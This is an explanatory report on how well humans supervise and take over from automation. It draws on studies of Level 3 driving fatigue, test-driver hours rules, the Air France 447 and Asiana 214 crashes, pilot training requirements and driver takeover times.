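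People found the Level 3 ride less demanding than Level 2 (by 0.54 standard deviations) and manual driving (by 0.69). They also felt sleepier at Level 3 than when driving manually, by about 0.8 points on the Karolinska scale (0.41 standard deviations). Scalp electrodes also picked up stronger alpha waves, which tend to strengthen with fatigue, at Level 3 than in manual driving (by 0.41 standard deviations), and weaker theta waves, which tend to strengthen with mental effort (by 0.25).

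These effects are small to moderate, but they appeared within 17 minutes in people who were new to the experience. However, a safety driver's job is closer to the Level 2 ride, where the researchers found no difference in workload from manual driving. Having to watch the car may have kept people busy for a quarter of an hour, but the ride was too short to show whether it would keep them busy for a whole shift.

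A conversation may help manage fatigue. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, tested an AI voice agent with 40 people in a Level 3 prototype on a closed track, in drives of about 50 minutes. Participants first watched videos and responded to three takeover requests, then sat through seven repetitive three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, the agent talked to 25 of them for two minutes about what they could see around them, while the other 15 had no conversation.

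Average sleepiness rose from 3.15 before the drive to 4.29 before the conversation. It then fell among participants who talked to the agent, and they were significantly less sleepy than the others at the start of the last lap. They gave that rating only minutes after the conversation, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. The comparison group had no interruption, so a simple chime might have worked as well as a conversation. Participants also knew the study was about conversational agents, which could have influenced their ratings.

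Some drivers, however, said the agent made it harder to focus on the road. One touched the steering wheel when the voice began, apparently thinking it was a takeover request. A car's questions to its driver therefore need to sound quite different from an alarm.

Reducing sleepiness is useful mainly if it helps people take over from the automation. Cockram and colleagues cite work by Mahajan and colleagues in which a voice agent played recorded messages every three minutes during a 30-minute Level 3 drive. Participants with the agent were less sleepy than those without it and had no microsleeps (brief, involuntary moments of sleep). In a follow-up study, people with the agent were 39% more likely to take over successfully.

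Waymo's in-car questions use the same idea with less conversation. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of such tasks is short-lived, so the car repeats them when the specialist has been inactive. But a specialist who answers the questions every day may start answering without thinking, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

Researchers also have to be careful not to assume that a boring drive has tired everyone. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of smells and sounds as reminders to take over, uses 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. The researchers treat this as a setting where fatigue is likely, but do not assume that all participants reached the same state.

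### When the system improves

Bainbridge's point that the most reliable systems may need the most training applies to test fleets, because the specialist has less to do as engineers improve the car. Favaro and colleagues cite research from several industries, including a pooled analysis of 18 studies, in which people performed worse as the degree of automation rose. They add that researchers have not yet measured precisely how large this effect is in driving.

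To illustrate the possible effect on risk with invented numbers, suppose that early in testing a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the specialist misses 1% of them. Later the car makes one every 10,000 miles, but the specialist, who now goes months without having to step in, misses 20%. The specialist is twenty times as likely to miss each mistake, but the number missed per million miles falls from 100 to 20 because the car makes far fewer mistakes.

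A better car can therefore be safer per mile even though its supervisor has become less reliable. But the total number of mistakes the supervisor misses can still rise if the company drives much more. In ten million miles of testing, the supervisor would miss 200 mistakes, twice as many as in the first million miles. Cutting training or crew size at this stage could make the supervisor even less reliable. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to anticipate, since engineers tend to fix the common ones first.

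Regulators do not always allow for this. The California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, requires companies to match a test driver's training and experience to the technical maturity of the system. A company could take this to mean that drivers need less training for a mature system, an assumption Favaro and colleagues warn against, or that they need different training, with more emphasis on staying alert.

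California has also dropped a reporting requirement that gave a rough idea of how much test drivers had to do. Companies used to report every time a driver or the system switched off automated driving. Now they report only takeovers that follow a failure affecting the system's ability to drive. The DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports did not offer meaningful insight into safety. The reports were a poor measure of how safe a car was because they mixed serious problems with routine caution, but they were more useful for showing how rarely a driver had to step in.

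### Hours and breaks

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Every test driver must be able to take over immediately. Under the text that the DMV published for comment in January, people who test heavy automated trucks must also follow truck drivers' hours limits. The sections on test drivers contain no hours limit for lighter vehicles and no requirement to manage fatigue, although companies that use remote drivers must describe how they assess and reduce it.

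| Worker | Maximum time driving or flying | Maximum working day | Rest beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline pilot in a two-person crew | 8 or 9 hours | 9 to 14 hours | 10 hours |
| US truck driver carrying goods between states | 11 hours | No driving after the 14th hour | 10 hours |
| Test driver of a heavy automated truck in California | Same as for truck drivers | Same as for truck drivers | Same as for truck drivers |
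| Test driver of an automated car in California | None in the testing rules | None in the testing rules | None in the testing rules |

This difference makes some sense, because a heavy truck can do more damage and truck drivers already had an hours rule. But it has little to do with fatigue, since watching an automated car for 12 hours is about as monotonous as watching an automated truck. Employment law still gives car testers breaks, but it was not written to keep them vigilant.

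Around 2020, the technology company Pronto.ai asked the US truck regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, to let truck drivers drive for 13 hours within a 15-hour period if they used Pronto.ai's driver assistance system and a video safety programme. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the regulator refused because the company had not shown that this would be at least as safe as the existing limits. Airlines that want to exceed their duty limits face a similar test.

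The regulator is developing rules for automated trucks, and Heavy Duty Trucking lists hours of service among the questions raised by driverless operation. Companies have a strong incentive to remove the driver. Industry representatives say that autonomous trucks need no mandatory rest breaks and can run nearly 24 hours a day, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026). A truck that still needs a test driver could run that long only if drivers worked in shifts.

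In the European Union, Regulation 561/2006 limits lorry drivers to nine hours of driving on most days and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. It exempts vehicles undergoing road tests for technical development, which seems to include many automated lorries. National authorities may set their own conditions for a trial. Even where the EU rule applies, four and a half hours is a long time to watch a system that rarely fails. In 2022, Favaro and colleagues noted that guidance on testing prototypes in the United States and Britain mentioned fatigue only briefly, in connection with driver monitoring.

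China leaves much of the detail of regulating self-driving vehicles to its cities. Singapore Law Watch's *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles* describes China as having no clear national regulations for these vehicles. China issued national trial rules for road tests in 2021, and draft local rules from Shenzhen's transport bureau and Xiamen's industry bureau (2026) build on them. In September 2025, the China Road Traffic Safety Association issued a revised standard on the competence, training and assessment of the staff who keep automated vehicles safe.

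Singapore's Land Transport Authority requires a safety operator in every trial vehicle. When the ride-hailing company Grab began a six-month shuttle trial in July 2025, the operator sat behind the wheel of a minibus on a fixed 3.9 km loop (Malay Mail, 2025). A short, familiar route like this is easier to automate but more monotonous for the operator.

Safety operators in Singapore have duties besides watching the road. ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026) lists vehicle checks before and after each run, coordination with field teams and records of anything unusual. Grab also expects its operators to look after passengers. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), some operators objected to the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". These other duties may keep an operator more alert, especially if they provide a break from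 watching the road. But talking to a passenger or writing a report while the bus is moving could distract the operator from a hazard.

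## How are pilots trained to take over from automation, and how well does it work?

Pilots can fail to take over from automation because they misunderstand what it is doing, because its failure startles or surprises them, or because they have lost the skill to fly the aircraft or work out what is wrong. Airlines now train pilots for all of these problems through stall practice, more flying by hand and clearer duties for the pilot who is not flying. Simulator experiments suggest that pilots cope better with an emergency if their practice was unpredictable. The US rule on this training lists exercises but does not require any of them to be a surprise.

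### Air France flight 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547. The account below comes from the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

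Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which they no longer prevent a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
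|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 0:11 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". The pilot flying makes large, rapid movements to level the wings and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 0:25 | The other pilot says they are climbing and asks him several times to descend. He lowers the nose somewhat, but the climb continues. |
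| 0:31 | The left-hand airspeed display recovers. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying sets full thrust and pulls the nose up. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 1:32 | The other pilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost immediately without saying so. |
| About 1:37 | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
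| About 2:12 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| About 3:42 | Both co-pilots move their sidesticks at once. The pilot flying says "go ahead you have the controls". |
| 4:23 | The recording ends. Everyone aboard died. |

The engines worked normally throughout, and the left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The pilots needed to hold a steady nose angle and suitable thrust while they found the procedure for unreliable airspeed. All three had practised that procedure in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but not at high altitude. The co-pilots never connected the procedure with what they were seeing.

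The disconnection startled both pilots, and the BEA concluded that they managed the shock poorly. They had also never practised recovering from a stall at cruising altitude, where an aircraft flies much closer to a stall than at lower altitudes. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, when they expected the warning and had already prepared their response.

They lost track of the automation too. The other pilot read out the change to alternate law, but the pilot flying may not have realised that the aircraft could now stall. The flight director, which displays bars to guide where a pilot points the nose, disappeared and came back in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody called out the mode, and the pilot flying may have followed the bars.

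The recordings show what the pilots did and said, but the BEA had to infer what they believed. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Pilots had learned in theory lessons that shaking could mean either a stall or excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

The stall warning may have added to the confusion. When measured airspeed drops below 60 knots, the system treats its readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air as invalid and silences the warning. When the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, which could have made lowering the nose seem like a mistake.

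### Mode confusion on Asiana flight 214

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and toward what goal. In mode confusion, the pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. The automation was working as designed when mode confusion helped cause an Asiana Boeing 777 to hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

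The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the crew lost automatic control of their speed:

1. The aircraft was too high five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode that makes the aircraft head for a preset altitude.
2. The preset altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
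4. He pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended with its engines idling and nothing maintaining its speed.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. At 500 feet the speed was correct, 137 knots, but falling quickly, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing at that point. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

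The pilots told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the approach speed. They missed two chances to correct the mistake, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the investigation. The pilot flying did not call out his change of mode, and a callout might have led a colleague to question it. He then asked for the flight director to be switched off. The autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, but they never were.

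The co-pilots of flight 447 knew that they were flying by hand. The Asiana pilot also knew that he was steering, but he thought the automation was still controlling the speed, so he did not know that he had anything to take over, and no alarm had alerted him. Waymo's second alert, for specialists who switch a car to manual driving without noticing, is meant to prevent the same kind of mistake.

Lack of skill contributed too. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The pilot flying was experienced, but outside a simulator he had never made a visual approach without a radio signal showing the correct descent path. The NTSB also cited fatigue, poor monitoring and Boeing's inadequate description of how the autothrottle worked.

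### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reaction to something sudden and intense that seems threatening, such as a loud bang. The body flinches within about a tenth of a second, and if the threat continues, the heart beats faster and stress hormones rise. Surprise is a reaction to something that contradicts expectations and is hard to explain. Even a quiet event can cause it, such as an instrument reading that makes no sense.

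*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) tested startle and surprise separately. In the study, 26 professional pilots flew eight scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. The researchers intended a lightning strike to startle the pilots without surprising them much, a blank display to surprise them without startling them, and heavy cargo sliding towards the tail to do both.

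Meanwhile, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots who reported being more startled responded more slowly, but Chen and colleagues found no significant link between surprise and response speed.

Surprise could still be harmful. The task measured how quickly pilots could process simple information in the 28 seconds after an event, and a pilot might click promptly while misdiagnosing the problem. Pilots in an experiment also expect something to happen, which makes them hard to surprise.

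On flight 447, startle may partly explain the first sharp pull on the sidestick. But the crew then failed to recognise the stall for more than three minutes, which looks more like surprise at events they never understood.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that people who only monitor automation would lose both their manual skill and their working knowledge. Airline pilots seem to lose the knowledge more easily than the skill.

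*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While arriving at an airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 11 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble during the busy few minutes when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two manual conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speeds during this maneuver.

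They did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Almost all the pilots could still tune the beacon, so they remembered how the equipment worked. The serious errors came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

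The researchers also disabled the system that warns pilots about instrument faults, and then introduced three faults. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with their altimeter, but five did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, as they had on flight 447, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

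About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their thinking skills if they "set it and forget it" instead of following what the automation is doing.

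This is plausible, but 16 pilots are a small sample and nobody had tested them before they began using automation. Some may always have been weak navigators who tended to daydream. The co-pilot in the simulator also had instructions not to point out problems, so a normal crew would probably have caught some of the errors.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots follow a radio beam down to the runway by hand, without an autopilot or flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

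Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that they erode. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in flight operations, such as straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation from the ideal path, which can reveal a decline long before it becomes dangerous. A long-haul pilot can be noticeably rusty and still land safely. Haslbeck and Hoermann also studied nearly eight times as many pilots. Casner and colleagues also noticed some rustiness and recommended more practice without the flight director.

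The studies differ on what protects hand-flying skills. Casner and colleagues emphasise learning them thoroughly at the start, and found no significant link between recent practice and errors during arrival and approach. Their study included so few pilots that they could easily have missed a link, so the larger study is better evidence on this point. However, that study compared existing groups of pilots, and long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways.

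Both studies tested hand-flying mostly at the end of a flight, when pilots get some practice at it, so they provide little evidence that pilots can hand-fly well at 35,000 feet.

### Emergencies that pilots expect

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. In a 2013 study, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots responded to emergencies in a simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergency matched their training. When the same emergencies appeared in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

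A pilot who knows what is about to fail practises responding to the problem but not recognising it. This may be why pilots in the 2014 experiment whose airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspected that the practice covered only a few familiar failures.

Regulators can also miss weaknesses when tests are predictable. The BEA found that the French authority's inspections of Air France had never revealed the co-pilots' weakness in hand-flying. The BEA recommended that simulator training include surprise.

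Unpredictable practice seems to help. In a Dutch simulator, 20 airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a light aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it under the same conditions. The other ten faced changes in the type of failure, its timing and the wind, and had to work out what had gone wrong. The second group took longer to identify some failures during practice.

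All 20 pilots then faced a new combination of failures without warning. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The difference is large, even for such a small experiment. But the test came soon after the practice, so it does not show whether the benefit would last until a real emergency months or years later.

### What the rules require

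In 2013 the FAA issued *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, a rule that put more emphasis on manual handling and added training in recovering from stalls and upsets. In an upset, the aircraft is in an unintended and potentially dangerous attitude or at an unsafe speed. Many simulators could not yet reproduce a full stall, and the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA would not enforce this part of the rule until March 2019.

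The current text, as it stood in July 2026, is in the eCFR's *Pilots*. Every 24 months, US airline pilots must practise these exercises in an advanced simulator:

- slow flight by hand
- flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings
- a departure and an arrival by hand, using instruments
- recovery from an upset
- recovery from a full stall, with an instructor's guidance

They must also practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months.

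The list covers both the unreliable airspeed and the full stall that the crew of flight 447 faced. But an airline can comply even if it tells pilots beforehand exactly what will happen, and pilots who expect the airspeed readings to fail do not have to diagnose the failure. Two years is also a long gap between sessions. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots' thinking skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Airline pilots fly all year, but they may never encounter a stall between sessions.

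According to EASA, a regulation that came into force in December 2018 made upset training part of pilot licensing in Europe. EASA's *Experience requirements and prerequisites for the issue of class or type ratings* requires pilots to complete an upset course before they qualify on certain aircraft, unless they have recently had equivalent airline training or meet another exception.

Airlines also have to keep up the training. Britain adopted the European system, and in *AMC1 ORO.FC.220&230 Operator conversion training and checking & recurrent training and checking*, the UK CAA advises airlines to include some upset prevention training every 12 months and cover all of it within three years. In its guidance, EASA tells airlines to build crew resource management (CRM) into upset training and to address startle and surprise.

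### Watching, calling out and taking over

The FAA's fullest advice on taking over from automation is in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding. It makes both pilots responsible for knowing where the aircraft is going and being able to fly it by hand at any time.

**Monitoring.** The BEA called the second co-pilot on flight 447 the "pilot not flying", an older name for the pilot monitoring. The Flight Safety Foundation says US airlines must give pilots a chance to demonstrate monitoring in full simulated flights.

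The second co-pilot did part of this job by noticing the climb and telling his colleague to descend. The BEA judged that his instructions were imprecise but enough for the moment. He then became preoccupied with calling the captain back. The FAA wants airlines to specify how large a deviation requires a call-out and when the monitoring pilot should take control. Under a "two-challenge rule", for example, a pilot takes over if a colleague does not respond properly to two warnings.

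Better job descriptions may not be enough to make people monitor well. Casner and colleagues questioned whether people can get better at all at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

Pilots learn to read the mode aloud from the display, say what it will make the aircraft do and check that the aircraft does it. A pilot who reads out "HOLD" also has to know that the autothrottle is no longer controlling the speed. After the San Francisco crash, the NTSB recommended that Asiana reinforce these call-outs in its training. This safeguard takes little effort, but pilots can start making the call-outs out of habit, as they can with checklist answers.

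**Turning the automation off.** If the automation does something unexpected, the FAA advises pilots to return it to its previous state or disconnect it, and to analyse the problem afterwards. This stops them from trying to reprogram a computer while the aircraft goes the wrong way. But the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director are separate systems. The Asiana pilot disconnected the autopilot and was then surprised by the part of the automation that was still on. Pilots therefore need to practise with different combinations of these systems, as the FAA recommends.

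**Handing over control.** When one pilot hands over to the other, the FAA recommends three steps:

1. The first pilot says "You have the flight controls."
2. The second replies "I have the flight controls."
3. The first repeats "You have the flight controls" and looks to confirm it.

On Air France flight 447, control changed hands twice within moments without a verbal handover. The FAA warns that after a sudden takeover both pilots may try to fly, leaving nobody to monitor. One pilot has decided to take over, while the other may still be working out what happened. Pilots should practise switching roles in both directions, as well as expected and unexpected takeovers from automation.

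### Flying by hand with passengers aboard

Simulator time is limited, so the FAA also encourages pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, including whole departures and arrivals from time to time. The captain should decide case by case whether to do so, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

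Hand-flying improves pilots' skills for later flights, but it adds to the crew's workload and removes some protection on the current one, so it makes most sense on a quiet day with a rested crew. Long-haul pilots probably need it most but have the fewest opportunities, because they make few landings and share them with relief pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting them fly some short-haul routes.

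However, a pilot who steers by hand while following the flight director and the moving map mainly practises steering, the skill that held up best in the 2014 experiment. Practising the weaker skills means navigating without the map or diagnosing a fault, which is harder to justify with passengers aboard. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could practise these skills on ordinary computer-based simulators, which would cost much less than full-motion ones.

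## How quickly and how well can drivers take over from an automated car?

In experiments, drivers take just under three seconds on average to make their first deliberate input after an automated car asks them to take over, though some need several times as long. Trained test drivers on public roads have taken about one second. Neither figure measures whether the driver understood the traffic. A driver at motorway speed may have ten seconds to take over, whereas the crew of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes to work out what was happening.

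### From the request to the first input

Suppose a woman is watching a film in a Level 3 car when it detects that roadworks have closed the lane ahead. To take over, she has to:

1. notice the chime, light or vibration
2. put the film aside
3. look at the road and the mirrors
4. understand the situation, including which lane is closing and how fast the cars behind are approaching
5. decide whether to brake or change lanes
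6. turn the wheel or press a pedal

These steps overlap, and her hands may reach the wheel before she has checked a mirror.

Takeover time runs from the request to take over to the driver's first deliberate input. The time budget is how long the car allows before it stops driving. If a driver approaching roadworks has a budget of seven seconds and responds after three, she has four seconds left to get past them. The quality of the takeover is how well she does that, which researchers judge by measures such as lane position, harsh braking and how close the car came to a collision.

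*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It counts an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by more than about 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Other researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands touch the wheel. The review excludes those studies because the time drivers take to get their hands into place varies little between scenarios. Much of that movement may be reflex, so it can happen before the driver has understood the situation.

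In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) put 40 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 55 or 65 mph, then handed over control on an S-bend with a sound and an icon but no advance warning. The car drifted out of its lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. Half had not seen the icon. Most (78%) first steered and accelerated instead of braking, and about a third of them later recalled braking.

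This was a harsh test, since a Level 3 car should give the driver some notice and leaving the lane in a simulator is harmless. The participants' confidence is still worrying. A car that checks only for a hand on the wheel or a foot on a pedal would make the same mistake.

Drivers may also look at the road without yet understanding the traffic around them. The same report lists an experiment by Forster and colleagues in which people reading a magazine looked up within about 1.4 seconds of a non-urgent request to take over, but took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to get their hands on the wheel. Neither time measures when they understood what the other cars were doing.

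Deciding what to do also takes time. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator experiments with 54 drivers each. The car suggested an action, such as swerving to avoid another vehicle, and the driver chose whether to follow it. The researchers had already asked 315 people how much they valued safety and saving time in such situations. With more than about 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers came close to the choices that best fit those values. With less time, they defaulted to simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested. That is often sensible, but a driver who always swerves will sometimes swerve for a false alarm.

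### Who the drivers were

The figure of just under three seconds comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who combined 129 studies totalling 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. Liang and colleagues call these 520 takeover cases, but each is the average (or sometimes the median) for a group, so individual drivers' times must have varied even more.

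The fastest and slowest times come from very different tasks. In one of the quickest conditions, which averaged 0.87 seconds, people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, a countdown gave people 60 seconds to take over, and they took about 20.

Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in manufacturers' road tests. The data come from *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019), which analysed California tests from 2014 to 2017. Averages for the four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

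| | Experiments | California road tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Volunteers, often students | Companies' test drivers |
| Before the takeover | Usually doing another task, such as reading or typing | Watching the road and the system |
| Setting | Nearly always a simulator | Public roads |
| Average takeover time | 2.72 seconds | 1.14 seconds |

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the drivers in the first year or so of the California tests. Google told the state that its test drivers went through rigorous formal training, and they had instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary. When the system failed, Google's drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average, and Mercedes-Benz's drivers took 0.84 seconds. All but 13 of these 652 takeovers happened on streets, not highways. These drivers were already watching the road and had no other activity to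 put aside, so their times are useful for judging safety drivers but not owners of Level 3 cars.

Liang and colleagues take the gap between the two averages as a sign that people respond differently in real cars and simulators, but this evidence is weak because the people and their tasks also differed. Eriksson and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which no driver had another task. Their drivers averaged 3.08 seconds in a real car on a closed track and 4.56 seconds in a simulator. Drivers may feel less urgency in a simulator because they know they cannot be hurt.

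Another problem with the road data is their age. California required companies to report takeover times only in early versions of its annual reports, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times grew longer as the cars covered more miles, and suggested that drivers had come to trust the system more. Complacency would produce the same pattern. Today's test cars fail less often, so their drivers may well be slower to take over than drivers were in 2015.

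### What slows drivers down

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing separate experiments. The table shows the average differences they found.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
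| Eyes closed before the request, compared with being alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic, compared with none | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something that needs no hands | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A request with sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

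The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies.

**Other tasks.** Holding a device seems to delay a takeover more than thinking about something else does. Moving the arms from a tablet to the wheel can take longer than noticing and processing the request to take over. Tasks that only involve listening or thinking showed no clear effect on takeover time, though they could still affect how well the driver understands what is happening on the road. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently, and that a mounted screen could be safer.

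In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone changed these times by less than 0.4 seconds. The slower responses in heavier traffic may reflect caution, since a driver who checks the next lane before swerving into it responds later than one who does not.

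Studies that compared drivers in their twenties with drivers of around 70 found no consistent difference in takeover time, although older people usually have slower reactions. This may be because older drivers take over promptly out of caution or are less involved in other tasks. Li and colleagues, however, found that older drivers took 4.33 seconds to take over after reading, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger drivers. In the simulator study of the S-bend, drivers over 55 stayed closest to the centre of the lane.

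**Fatigue.** Few of the studies recorded how drowsy their participants were, so Zhang and colleagues could not estimate the effect of drowsiness. The 1.19-second delay for closed eyes probably understates it, because a driver who has fallen asleep also has to wake up fully, as a pilot does after a nap in the cockpit. Favaro and colleagues found no clear decline in performance after longer periods of automated driving, but their simulated drives lasted at most half an hour.

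In most of the 129 studies, people took over more than once. People are about a second faster the second time, so a driver who has not had a takeover request for months would probably take longer than the overall average.

### What the average hides

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) issues a takeover request 300 metres before a stationary lorry and holds its speed until the driver responds. The driver has a time budget of ten seconds before the car reaches the lorry. Firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, would stop the car in 75 metres. A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds has travelled about 82 metres and stops with more than 140 metres to spare. A driver who brakes after eight seconds has responded within the time budget but hits the lorry at nearly 50 km/h.

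Late responses like this are more common than you would expect from the average, because takeover times are skewed. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a few people take very long. The Mercedes-Benz times that Dixit and colleagues analysed had a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds. This is larger than their average, which suggests a long tail of slow responses.

The older drivers in Li's experiment averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds. If they followed a lognormal curve, which is skewed, with the same average and standard deviation, it would be about one in 80. A system designed with a time budget equal to the average would then give 42% of these drivers too little time, even before they had done anything about the hazard.

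This calculation is probably too pessimistic for a real ten-second budget, because the drivers in that experiment were in no hurry. Drivers tend to take longer when they have more time, for example to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. In a study by Wu and colleagues, average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second budget.

Still, cars should not be designed around the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. They warn that their results cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on extreme cases such as a driver who is asleep. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes takeovers look quicker than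 they were.

### How long should the time budget be?

Researchers have mostly tested fixed time budgets. Seven seconds is a common choice, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the situation. The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend five to 15 seconds. Six of the nine that compared several budgets recommended the longest one they tried, so an even longer one might have been better.

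The right budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80.

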